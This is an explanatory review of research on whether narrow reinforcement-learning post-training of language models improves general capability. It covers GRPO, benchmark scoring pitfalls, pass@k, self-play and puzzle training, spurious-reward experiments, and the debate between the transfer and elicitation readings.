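# How to judge claims that narrow post-training improves general capability

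## What the claim says and how it is usually tested

Narrow post-training means further training an already trained language model on one kind of task, such as mathematics problems, logic puzzles or a game. Many research papers report that a model trained this way also scores higher on other kinds of test, and conclude that its general capability has improved. For example, a model trained on logic puzzles might then do better at competition mathematics. The reported gains are often only a few percentage points, and researchers disagree about what they show. Most of the public evidence comes from open models with 1.5 to 35 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), which are small compared with the strongest commercial systems.

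### From pre-training to verifiable rewards

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) given the text so far, and it writes by drawing one token after another. Developers first pre-train it on a large body of text, adjusting its parameters to raise the probability of the tokens that actually come next. The pre-trained model can continue a document but is unreliable at answering questions. Post-training is everything developers do to the model after pre-training.

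*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes a complete post-training recipe for Meta's Llama 3.1 models. The first stage is supervised fine-tuning on prompts paired with worked answers. Each update raises the probability of the worked answer, token by token. The second stage is preference tuning on pairs of answers, one better than the other. The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name the paper introduced. In this stage, the model writes its own answers instead of copying worked ones. A program checks each answer and gives a fixed reward if it passes and nothing if it fails. For GSM8K, a dataset of school arithmetic problems, the program compares the final number in the answer with the correct one.

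A verifiable reward gives the model only a yes or no at the end, which is less information than a worked answer with every step. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of that field, calls such feedback weak but scalable, and lists as an open problem when yes-or-no rewards are enough and when training needs richer feedback. It also matters for the whole dispute that RLVR can only reward answers the model already produces at least some of the time.

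A gain is measured against the starting model, which is the model just before the training under study. This is rarely a raw pre-trained model. In *Tülu 3*, the starting model for RLVR had already gone through the two earlier stages.

### One training step

The usual algorithm for RLVR is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). One step goes like this. The model writes a group of answers to the same question. The checker gives each answer a reward. The algorithm then computes an "advantage" for each answer, which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation:

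A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Suppose the model writes 16 answers to a question and 4 are right. A right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, so the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The update raises the probability of every token in the right answers and lowers that of every token in the wrong ones, in proportion to the advantage. If all 16 answers are right, or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

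Two mechanisms keep the model from changing too fast. One limits how much a single update can gain from shifting any token's probability, and the other is a penalty that grows as the model drifts from a frozen reference copy. An older algorithm, PPO, which Lambert and colleagues used, also trains a second network to estimate how much reward to expect. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, GRPO saves memory by omitting that network but usually needs many more answers per question. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 answers per question. DeepSeek's later reasoning model, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), used 16 answers to each of 32 questions at every step, and its first version trained for 10,400 steps.

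The reward often covers more than correctness. *DeepSeek-R1* adds an equally weighted format reward for putting the reasoning between designated tags. RLVR can therefore teach a model to format its answers for the checker as well as to get them right. Benchmark scoring programs can have equally strict formatting requirements.

### How a benchmark score comes about

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers. To score a model, the tester puts each question into a prompt, usually with an instruction such as "put the final answer in a box". A program extracts the final answer from the model's response, and a separate rule marks it right or wrong. The score is the share of answers marked right.

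A model's response varies from one attempt to the next because the model draws its tokens at random. A setting called temperature controls how much the response varies. If two candidate tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20% at temperature 1, they have 94% and 6% at temperature 0.5, and at temperature 0 the model always takes the more likely one. Reasoning models usually run at a temperature above zero, so a score based on a single attempt at each question changes from run to run. Testers therefore commonly report pass@1, the chance that one sampled answer is right, and estimate it by averaging over several answers per question. *DeepSeek-R1* uses temperature 0.6 and, on its smallest tests, 64 answers per question.

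Papers that report "pass@1" can measure it quite differently. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) lists the settings behind the published scores of 21 open models. Temperatures ranged from 0 to 0.7, and answers per question from 1 to 64.

Answer extraction, the step in which a marking program finds the answer in a model's response, can largely determine a test result. Sun and Meel (2026), in *SAT-RL*, trained models to solve logic puzzles by writing code for symbolic solvers, which are programs that search for solutions to formal constraints. Their in-domain test asks yes-or-no questions, so random answers should score about 50%. The starting model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B, scored 14.1%. The marking program could find an answer in fewer than 20% of its responses, so it could not have reached 20% however well it reasoned. After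 supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, it scored 97.2%. A version that skipped the supervised stage scored 54.9%, which Sun and Meel compare to random guessing in the right format, so its gain of about 40 points shows little sign of better logic.

Three mathematics tests recur throughout this literature. AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a hard high-school competition whose answers are whole numbers, so they are easy to mark. AMC'23 comes from the 2023 round of the American Mathematics Competitions. MATH-500 is a subset of MATH, a larger collection of competition problems.

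| Test | Questions | What one question is worth |
|---|---|---|
| AIME, one year | 30 | 3.3 points |
| AMC'23 | 40 | 2.5 points |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 0.2 points |

Because AIME and AMC are so small, careful testers sample more answers per question on them. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026), for instance, averages 32 answers per question on AIME and AMC but uses only one on MATH-500. Extra samples make the score on those 30 or 40 questions more stable, but they don't add new questions, and a different year's exam might have favoured a different model.

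These tests no longer distinguish between the best systems. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) notes that Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered every question on AIME 2025 correctly. The small open models in most transfer experiments often have room to improve, which is one reason the tests are still used.

### The parts of a claim

*Logic-RL* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2025) makes a typical claim. The starting model is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, which has 7 billion parameters. Xie and colleagues trained it on a narrow set of fewer than 5,000 "knights and knaves" puzzles, in which each character either always tells the truth or always lies and the solver has to work out who is who. After 3,600 steps of reinforcement learning with an algorithm related to GRPO, the model's scores had improved by 125% on AIME questions from 2021 to 2024 and by 38% on AMC questions from 2022 and 2023. Xie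 and colleagues take the result to suggest that the training develops "abstract problem-solving schemata" and not pattern matching tied to one domain.

One can inspect or measure the first four parts. The fifth is an argument, and the score difference alone does not prove it, so a reader could accept every number in *Logic-RL* and still doubt that the model learned the schemata.

Those percentages are relative gains, not percentage points. A model that goes from 4 right answers out of 30 to 9 has also improved by 125%, while its score has risen by 17 points, from 13% to 30%. The same rise in points gives a larger relative gain when the starting score is lower.

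If a model answers each question once, a gain of 3.3 points on AIME is one more correct answer. If it answers each question many times, the same gain could come from one problem that it used to miss every time and now always solves, or from ten problems that it now solves 10 percentage points more often. Sun and Meel sampled eight answers to each of the 30 questions of AIME 2025. Training on logic puzzles raised the number of correct answers from 208 to 212 out of 240, or from 86.7% to 88.3%. Those four extra answers are equivalent to half a question, and the model solved 28 of the 30 problems both before and after training. Sun and Meel rightly call the gain limited.

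*LogicPuzzleRL* (2025) reports changes of similar size across several training sets. It compares seven models, each trained on a different logic game, with the starting model, which averaged 44.51% on a group of mathematics tests. The seven averaged between 43.95% and 46.82%, with six above the starting model and one below. The best gained 2.3 percentage points, which the paper reports as a relative gain of 5.19%.

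Not all gains from RLVR are this small. The first version of DeepSeek's R1 went from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024 during training, or almost 19 more of its 30 questions. But that model had trained on mathematics, so AIME was an in-domain test, one with the same kind of task as the training. The disputed claims concern out-of-domain tests, which use a different kind of task. Gains on the two can differ greatly. In Sun and Meel's results, accuracy rose by 83 points on the puzzles used for training, by 26 points (from 33.9% to 59.9%) on a broad collection of other puzzles, and by less than 2 points on AIME, though the model had little room left to improve there.

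Lambert and colleagues, who gave RLVR its name, also did not promise general gains, and they warn that a higher average score "is not guaranteed". They trained on mathematics and on following precise instructions. In that stage, their 8-billion-parameter model rose from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K, while its average across all the tests rose from 64.4 to 64.8.

### Three readings of the same gain

A higher out-of-domain score has three main possible explanations. The first is transfer, where the training built a skill that also works on tasks unlike any in the training. The second is elicitation, where the starting model already had the ability and the training made it show that ability more consistently or in a form the marking program accepts. The third is that the gain is an artefact of testing, caused by chance, unequal test settings, leaked test questions or a biased grader.

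In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) ask whether RLVR gives a model new reasoning capability or mainly improves its selection among behaviours it could already produce. They treat measurement faults as a separate problem that can distort the answer. A higher pass@1 score can't settle the question because, as Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) point out in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, the score can rise either because the model can now solve new problems or because it has become more reliable on old ones.

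*DeepSeekMath* contains two of the readings. DeepSeek's researchers ran GRPO only on questions related to GSM8K and MATH, and the model improved on every benchmark they tried, including CMATH, a Chinese mathematics test, where its score rose from 84.6% to 88.8%. They present this as evidence of how effective reinforcement learning is despite the narrow data. Later they conclude that the improvement seems to come from bringing correct answers to the top of what the model would already have produced, "rather than the enhancement of fundamental capabilities". They based that conclusion on GSM8K and MATH, the two in-domain tests. It may well hold for CMATH too, but they did not check.

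A single gain can also have more than one of these causes. For example, a model might gain six points on MATH-500, which is 30 questions. Ten of those might be questions it previously answered correctly but without putting the answer in the required box. Five might come from a prompt that happens to suit the trained model better. The other fifteen might come from learning to check its work while training on puzzles. A paper that attributes all six points to transfer would then be half right, as would a critic who attributes them all to formatting and prompts. It is therefore usually more useful to ask how much of the gain each explanation accounts for.

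Developers use gains like these to choose training methods, and even to choose between versions of a single model. Lambert and colleagues examined their model every 40 to 100 training steps and kept the version that did best on their development tests. Hochlehnert and colleagues warn that unreliable evaluations can mislead people about what to adopt and skew what researchers work on next.

The claim matters to forecasters and safety evaluators for a different reason. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, a Transformer article by researchers behind the International AI Safety Report, an annual review of the evidence on AI risks, reports that all major general-purpose models now get reinforcement learning to improve their reasoning, and that the advance is greatest where answers are easy to verify. If skill from those areas spreads widely, progress in mathematics and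 code helps forecasters predict progress in fields where no program can check the answers, and evaluators have to look for dangerous abilities that nobody trained. If it spreads only to similar tasks, a rising mathematics score is much weaker evidence of what a model can do in medicine or law.

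## The case that narrow training builds general skill

Researchers who interpret out-of-domain gains as transfer argue that a reward based only on the final answer doesn't specify a method, so training strengthens whatever methods happened to produce correct answers. Many of the methods that work on hard puzzles are general, such as splitting the problem into cases, checking a result against the conditions, planning several steps ahead, and abandoning an approach that has failed. Mathematics problems require the same methods. If puzzle training makes the model use them more often or more reliably, the model should get better at mathematics without practising it.

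Maniparambil and colleagues make this argument for puzzles and mathematics, which share search, planning, verification and backtracking but differ in notation and framing. They claim that the model already has its mathematical knowledge from earlier training, and that the puzzles improve only how it searches and checks with that knowledge. This limit makes their argument easier to believe, because narrow training could have broad effects if it doesn't have to teach any facts.

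If the argument is right, scores should rise on tasks that share no content with the training. Learning from rewards should beat copying someone else's answers, since copying does not make the model find out what works. Different training tasks should help with different tests, depending on which procedures they exercise, and those procedures should appear in the model's answers to the new tasks. The main experiments, on models with 3 to 35 billion parameters, support these predictions unevenly.

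### Better mathematics after training on games and puzzles

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models on three simple games: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a two-player poker with only three cards) and a game of trading resources. The current version of the model plays both sides, so its opponent gets stronger as it does. Liu and colleagues argue that this keeps the model from memorizing a strategy that beats one particular opponent. The winner gets a reward of 1 and the loser gets −1, and the algorithm compares each reward with what that side usually gets in that game. Training ran for 400 steps with 128 samples per step.

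Their main starting model was Qwen3-4B-Base, which has 4 billion parameters and no post-training. They tested it on six mathematics benchmarks, a set of graduate-level science questions and a broad test of knowledge. Its average score rose from 34.0% to 44.5%, so the "up to 10%" in the paper's abstract means percentage points. Three training runs with different random seeds averaged 44.5%, give or take 0.5, so the gain is unlikely to be the result of a lucky run.

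They repeated the experiment on other starting models. The table also shows each model's results when they instead used supervised fine-tuning on 25,000 winning games played by a much larger model, Qwen3-32B.

| Starting model | Already post-trained? | Before | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | No | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | No | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
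| Octothinker-8B-Base | No | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Yes | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | Yes | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Yes | 74.1 | 71.9 | 75.9 |

Self-play raised all six averages, but the models without post-training gained 8 to 10.5 points and the others gained 2 points or less. Lack of room to improve can't explain the difference, because Llama started lowest and gained only 2.0. A likelier reason is that the post-trained models were already able to respond properly to exam questions, and the others gained some of that ability during self-play. Liu and colleagues included a few worked examples in the test prompt for the models without post-training, but not when they tested the same models after self-play. The examples should have offset part of the initial handicap, but they also mean that the before and after scores come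 from different test conditions.

Ordinary RLVR on a set of mathematics problems raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score by 12.0 points to 46.0%, while training on the games raised it by 10.5 points. Training on mathematics and then games raised it by 13.9 points to 47.9%. If the two kinds of training had taught different things, the combined gain should have been much larger. They seem to have taught mostly the same thing, which could be shared procedures or how to answer test questions properly.

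Training on puzzles can also keep mathematics out of the training data, but Maniparambil and colleagues argue that earlier studies could not isolate the effect of the puzzles. Enigmata mixed mathematics problems into both its supervised and reinforcement learning stages, so its gains in mathematics might have come from those problems. *Logic-RL* and *LogicPuzzleRL* trained only on puzzles, but they used tests no harder than AIME 2024 and mainly measured pass@1, which can't distinguish new ability from greater reliability.

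Their own experiment took OLMo3-7B-Instruct-SFT, an open model that had never had reinforcement learning, and trained it on four kinds of grid and logic puzzle. The main test was OlymMATH-Hard, a set of 100 olympiad-level problems. The share of problems that the model solved at least once in 32 attempts (pass@32) rose from 16% to 36%. Its chance of solving a problem in a single attempt rose only from 1.5% to 3.2%, so it still fails nearly every time.

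This design rules out mathematics practice during the two training stages, but not before them. The starting model's pre-training and instruction tuning included plenty of mathematics, and its makers' choice of that material may have mattered a great deal. The paper also reports a single training run for each recipe, and the 36% comes from the checkpoint with the best mathematics score, which probably inflates the result.

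### Learning from rewards and learning by copying

In Liu and colleagues' experiment on Qwen3-4B-Base, self-play beat imitation by almost 5 points, and doubling the number of expert games to about 52,000 did not help imitation. This is good evidence that learning from rewards adds something. But imitation alone produced 5.7 of self-play's 10.5-point gain, so more than half of the gain did not depend on the model discovering anything through trial and error.

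Liu and colleagues also ran a more informative control, in which they trained the same starting model on Kuhn poker against a fixed opponent, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. The model's win rate rose from 0% at step 16 to 62.5% at step 384, but its benchmark average ended at 33.4%, slightly below where it started. Training against a fixed Mistral model lowered the average to 29.6%, while self-play on the same game raised it to 43.4%. If practice with poker or with the required answer format had produced the gain from self-play, training against Gemini should have produced it too.

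That control is also a problem for the shared-procedure argument, because a model can evidently learn to win a narrow game from outcome rewards without gaining general skill. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the model exploiting a fixed opponent's weaknesses. Rewards can even train a model to stop writing out its reasoning, as happened when the researchers removed the separate reward baseline for each side of the game. The model then gave bare answers such as "bet", and its mathematics score fell from 35% to 12%.

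In the puzzle study, the starting model solved none of the puzzles, so reinforcement learning had no correct answers to reward. Maniparambil and colleagues therefore first fine-tuned it on puzzle solutions from a DeepSeek reasoning model, keeping only those that passed the checker. They then ran two versions of reinforcement learning on the fine-tuned model, one with the ordinary reward and one with an added bonus for correct answers whose reasoning had a low probability under the fine-tuned model.

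| Stage | OlymMATH-Hard, pass@32 | AIME 2025, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 16.0% | 9.4% |
| After imitation | 23.0% | 27.0% |
| After ordinary reinforcement learning | 29.0% | 29.6% |
| After reinforcement learning with the bonus | 36.0% | 28.5% |

Reinforcement learning accounts for 13 of the 20 points gained on the hard test, but for less than 3 of the roughly 20 gained on AIME. Most of the AIME gain came from imitating the puzzle solutions of a DeepSeek model, and DeepSeek trains its reasoning models on mathematics. Those solutions contained no mathematics problems, but they may well have passed on habits the DeepSeek model had acquired by solving such problems.

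The bonus is promising, but the evidence for it is thin. Of the 25 problems that only one version solved, the version with the bonus solved 16 and the ordinary version solved 9. Tossing a fair coin 25 times gives a split at least that uneven almost a quarter of the time.

### Whether the kind of training matters

If any reinforcement learning at all produced the same gains on every test, shared procedures would be a poor explanation. Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025), in *REASONING GYM*, built a library that allows a direct comparison. It has more than 100 programs that generate fresh puzzles and problems at adjustable difficulty and check the answers. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO on one category of task at a time and tested it on others, with three runs of each evaluation. (In a companion experiment within categories, each test had 50 problems.)

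Training on logic raised the score on cognition tasks, which involve spotting patterns and rules, from 11.6% to 24.9%. Training on games raised algebra from 23.8% to 45.6%. The paper gives these gains as 13.3% and 21.8%, which are percentage points; the relative gains are 115% and 91%. It reports 16 of the 29 possible pairings of different categories. Scores rose in 13 of them and fell in 3, and the 3 include both tests on ARC, a set of abstract grid puzzles.

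Because a program generates every question, learning the answer format is a better explanation for these gains than memorizing answers. The reward included 1.0 for a correct answer and 0.2 for correct formatting, and Stojanovski and colleagues attribute the jump in reward at the start of training to the model learning the format. They scored the final tests on accuracy alone, but a correct answer in the wrong form can still fail. The starting model got 0.8% on geometry, where some tasks require coordinates rounded to three decimal places or an angle with a degree sign.

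Formatting can't fully explain the gains, though. Training on algorithmic tasks raised geometry scores by 22.3 points, while training on games raised them by only 6.0, although both used the same format reward. The content of the training must have mattered, or at least how well the model learned from it. Some of the categories are also more alike than their names suggest. The paper's overview lists sums and greatest common divisors among the algorithmic tasks, which makes a gain in algebra less surprising.

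The improvement in algebra after training on games is harder to explain by shared procedures. In the companion experiment, training on games raised the score on an unseen game from 0% to only 3.3%. Stojanovski and colleagues suggest that skill at satisfying constraints carried over to algebra. But it would be odd for that skill to help much more with algebra than with another game, and a general change in how the model answers questions seems at least as likely.

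They also trained models on the library's algebra, arithmetic and geometry tasks and tested them on established benchmarks. The effect on MATH scores depended heavily on the starting model. After similar training, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct gained 9.7 points and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained 1.1. Both gained half a point on GSM8K, which is less than the standard error of either score.

Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Play to Generalize*, report a similar match between training and test in a model that takes images as well as text. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 36,000 examples from the arcade game Snake and 36,000 from a task of judging how far an object has rotated. The model improved more on visual mathematics tests, on average, than a comparable model trained on mathematics. Snake helped more with questions about coordinates, and the rotation task helped more with questions about angles and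 lengths, as expected if skills transfer through shared procedures. However, although the training included no mathematics problems, the Snake prompts contained mathematical hints written by GPT-4o, such as calculating the distance to the nearest apple on a grid.

### Looking for the procedures in the answers

A score can't show which procedures a model used, so some researchers count them. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 label the reasoning in 290 games of Kuhn poker and 46,792 solutions to mathematics problems. Late in training, case-by-case analysis appeared in 72% of the games and 71% of the mathematics solutions, which Liu and colleagues call near-perfect transfer. Expected-value calculation appeared in 78% of the games and 28% of the solutions, and pattern recognition in 35% of the games and 45% of the solutions.

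Those percentages compare games with mathematics at the same point in training, not before and after it. Splitting a problem into cases is standard practice in mathematics, and a model that already did it in 71% of its solutions before playing poker would produce the same match. Evidence of transfer would require the rate in mathematics to rise during training, preferably by more than in a model trained against a fixed opponent.

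Maniparambil and colleagues compared the model's reasoning across training stages. They trained a small classifier to label each passage of reasoning with one of nine roles, such as computing, checking, proposing a hypothesis or backtracking. They then applied it to the model's answers on OlymMATH-Hard. After the model learned to imitate the puzzle solutions, checks rose from 0.1 to 4.0 per answer and hypotheses rose from almost none to 2.0. The model had never seen these procedures applied to mathematics during the puzzle training, so this is direct evidence that a way of working can carry over from one domain to another.

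But the model learned these procedures by copying. Ordinary reinforcement learning then doubled the average length of the longest unbroken run of setting up, computing and checking, from 3.2 passages to 6.6, while it cut hypotheses by 70% and backtracking by 80%. Maniparambil and colleagues think this happened because the model had become good at the training puzzles and rarely needed a second approach. So the rewards strengthened some general procedures and suppressed others, including ones that hard mathematics needs. This does not show that outcome rewards make a model discover general procedures.

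The bonus for unusual reasoning restored backtracking to its earlier level and hypotheses to about 60% of theirs, but the evidence that these changes caused the higher score is weak. On the 16 problems that only this version solved, just 3 of its 24 correct answers proposed an approach and then abandoned it. This pattern may still help, since it was much rarer in wrong answers (8 of 488).

### Gains that appear within ten steps

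*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a report from Alibaba's Qwen team, tests transfer between computer environments. The model has to predict what an environment will return after an action, such as what a terminal will print after a command. The team used reinforcement learning on terminal data alone to train a 35-billion-parameter model that had general post-training but no training on this task. They tested it on four kinds of environment every 10 training steps.

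| Environment | Before | After up to 100 steps | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal (trained) | 32.8 | 47.0 | 14.2 |
| Software engineering | 52.0 | 63.5 | 11.5 |
| Web search | 20.2 | 32.0 | 11.8 |
| Calls to external tools | 53.5 | 58.5 | 5.0 |

These scores measure how well the model predicted the environment's response. They don't directly measure whether it could fix software or find information. The full benchmark has about 470 software and 460 search items, so the gains don't depend on a handful of questions. The model didn't train on search or tool-call data during this stage, but software engineering is closer to the training task because programmers use the same kind of shell commands.

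The gains on all three untrained environments appeared within the first 10 steps and then held. The Qwen team take this as a sign that the training reinforces general knowledge of how environments respond to actions and how errors spread. Early gains are consistent with that explanation if the model already had most of the knowledge and needed only a little training to apply it, but they are equally consistent with quick adaptation to a format. A language model grades each prediction from 1 to 5 for format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and quality, and most of the training reward comes from the same five criteria. A model could learn in a few steps what kind of answer scores well, which would help in every environment. The gain in the search environment makes this a serious possibility, because terminal output contains very little about what a search engine would return.

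Separate scores for format and factual accuracy at step 10 would help distinguish the two readings. In the team's main training run, which covered seven kinds of environment, factual accuracy had the largest relative improvement, 11.3%. This is evidence against a pure format effect, but that run included search data.

The team's best evidence for a general skill comes from tests in which the model has to act. After reinforcement learning on prediction alone, with no tool use during that stage, the same starting model improved from 33.3% to 39.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks in a working terminal, and from 64.5% to 67.9% on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software faults to fix. It also gained 9.0 points on a test of function calling, which was not in the prediction training data. The model got better at the procedure itself too. When it predicted an environment's response in its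 reasoning before acting, it was right 78.3% of the time, up from 69.9%. These results are close to what the shared-procedure argument implies, and because a software fix has to work, higher grades from a language model can't explain the gain on SWE-Bench Verified. But the prediction training covered several kinds of environment, so the results don't show what terminal data alone would have achieved.

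## The case that training brings out ability the model already had

Many researchers think RLVR mostly makes a model use its existing ability more reliably. This is plausible because RLVR can only reward answers the model already produces. But hundreds of small training updates could add up to solutions that the starting model would almost never have written.

Researchers have tested this view by training models with almost no useful information and by trying to get the same gains from the starting model without any training. Nearly all of these experiments use models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and both train and test on mathematics, so they provide only indirect evidence about out-of-domain gains.

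### Gains from random and wrong rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an Alibaba model specialized in mathematics, varying only what earned the reward. The starting model scored 49.4% on MATH-500. The table shows the gain after 300 training steps.

| What earned the reward | Gain (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The starting model's most common answer | 27.1 |
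| A common answer that was wrong | 24.1 |
| Chance (each answer had a 50% chance of a reward) | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

A random reward carries no information about mathematics, so the 21.4 points must have come from something the model already had. That could include memorized test questions, the explanation that *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) favours. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu also argue that the paper reporting these gains, like several others, understates the starting model's score. Correcting that score would shrink every gain in the table. The result for rewarding wrong answers is harder to interpret because, as Shao and colleagues point out, many wrong answers are close to the right one, and the model still has to produce a readable final answer to earn the reward.

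The correct reward helped more than the random one, raising scores on AIME 2024 by 15.3 points compared with 10.2. It also had a clear lead on AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models' training data. The other rewards' effects there ranged from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 4.5.

The effect also depends on the model. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models often gained nothing from random or wrong rewards, and some got worse. Shao and colleagues trace much of the difference to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's tendency to write Python code in its answers, even though it couldn't run the code. It did this in 65% of its answers, and 60.9% of those were correct, compared with 28.0% of the answers without code. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to over 90%.

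Making the starting model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points to 64.4% without any training, about half the gain from training with correct rewards. The same sentence cut the score of the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B from 41.6% to 22.2%, because that model reasons worse in code. RLVR improved Qwen2.5-7B mainly by moving it away from code.

Choosing the better of two habits doesn't explain all of the improvement, however. Under the correct reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B used more code at first and then less, as its answers in ordinary language became more accurate. It also improved when the researchers withheld the reward from any answer containing Python. Shao and colleagues take the first result as a sign that the model was learning something real.

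### How a random reward can change a model

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so random rewards should push each answer up as often as down, and the pushes should cancel out. Shao and colleagues attribute the remaining effect to clipping, GRPO's limit on single updates, which they set at a 20% change in a token's probability. Once the probability has risen or fallen by more than that, clipping blocks pushes further in the same direction but still allows pushes back.

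This clipping rule affects rare and common tokens differently. A token with a probability of 2% reaches its upper limit at only 2.4%. A token with a probability of 85% would reach its limit at 102%, which is impossible, so clipping can raise its probability but never lower it. Over many updates, the model's strongest habits get stronger, which raises the score if those habits are good. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, random rewards no longer reliably raised the score, though some runs still improved by chance.

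Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute this account. They repeated the experiment several times on the same model and found that scores often rose without clipping and could fall with it. They also calculated that the unclipped part of the update is at least 17 times as large as clipping's correction. The repeated runs are better evidence than the calculation, which only compares sizes, because a small steady push adds up over many updates while random pushes tend to cancel.

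Chen and colleagues also found that random rewards improved a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers, so the effect isn't unique to Qwen. They suggest that random rewards do less damage to a model that is usually right. But by their formula, a random reward gives correct answers no advantage on average, however strong the model is. Their account therefore explains why random rewards harm strong models less, but not why those models improve.

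Although the mechanism is still unsettled, the experiment is useful as a control. The current version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends training with an uninformative reward for comparison. If a new method barely beats a random reward on the same model, the model probably learned very little from that method's reward.

### Training on a single problem

*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) uses a correct reward but only one problem, which the model attempts repeatedly. When Shao and colleagues reran the method on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model gained 26.0 points on MATH-500, compared with 29.1 from the full training set. One problem can't teach a model the algebra, geometry and number theory in that test, so the model must already have had most of that knowledge.

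The rerun often produced no gain in other model families, but it may understate how well the method works. Shao and colleagues used the same problem for every model and left out a part of the original method that keeps answers varied. Their version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 54.8%, while the original researchers' trained model scored 71.2% on the same test.

In *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026), training on one carefully chosen mathematics problem improved results in physics, chemistry and biology, and a problem written to combine several subjects worked better still. The paper attributes the gains to the reasoning skills that the problem exercises. That may be right, but the model must have learned its chemistry in earlier training. Some of the gains could also come from laying out answers better, which could help in every subject.

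### What repeated attempts can reveal

If training only makes a model more reliable, the starting model should solve the same problems when it gets enough attempts. Researchers test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is right. They usually draw a larger number of answers, n, count the correct ones, c, and calculate for each question:

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

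C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n, and C(n−c, k) is the number of ways to choose k that are all wrong, so the fraction is the share of selections with no correct answer. If one of four answers is correct, for example, three of the six possible pairs contain no correct answer, so pass@2 is 50%. Treating the observed 25% as the true chance of success would give 1 − 0.75², or 44%. That shortcut's estimate is too low on average, whereas the formula is unbiased. A benchmark's pass@k is the average over its questions.

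A model can improve on pass@1 and get worse on pass@k. For example, training might make it much better at one of a test's two questions but unable to solve the other.

| Model | Chance on question A | Chance on question B | pass@1 | pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting | 10% | 2% | 6% | 72% |
| Trained | 40% | 0% | 20% | 50% |

With 32 attempts at each problem, the starting model has a 97% chance of solving A and a 48% chance of solving B. The trained model is almost certain to solve A but never solves B. On average, the trained model solves more of the two problems when each model gets up to 13 attempts, and the starting model solves more from 14 attempts on.

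### Do starting models overtake trained ones?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, report this pattern in mathematics, code and questions about images. Trained models did better with one attempt, but starting models caught up and usually overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, a 32-billion-parameter starting model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 questions at least once, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Yue and colleagues conclude that the starting model sets the limit on what the trained model can do.

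With this many attempts, a model could reach some correct answers by luck, especially on AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Yue and colleagues therefore removed questions that the model could guess without reasoning, then read the solutions that reached the right answer on the hardest remaining ones. The starting model had produced at least one sound solution for five of the six questions they could judge. The code results followed the same pattern, and a program is very unlikely to pass a set of tests by luck.

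Their results over the course of training are more mixed than their conclusion. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH and tested it on 821 others from the same collection and on MATH-500.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
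| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

The first 150 steps produced most of the gain in pass@1 and hardly changed pass@256. On Omni-MATH, the next 300 steps raised pass@1 by 3 points and lowered pass@256 by more than 4. The loss of coverage looks more like a result of training for too long on 2,000 problems than a necessary effect of RLVR. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) examines that explanation. Reinforce++, one of the other algorithms tested, finished slightly ahead of the starting model at 256 attempts on both tests. Still, we would expect near-equal coverage if training mainly improved reliability.

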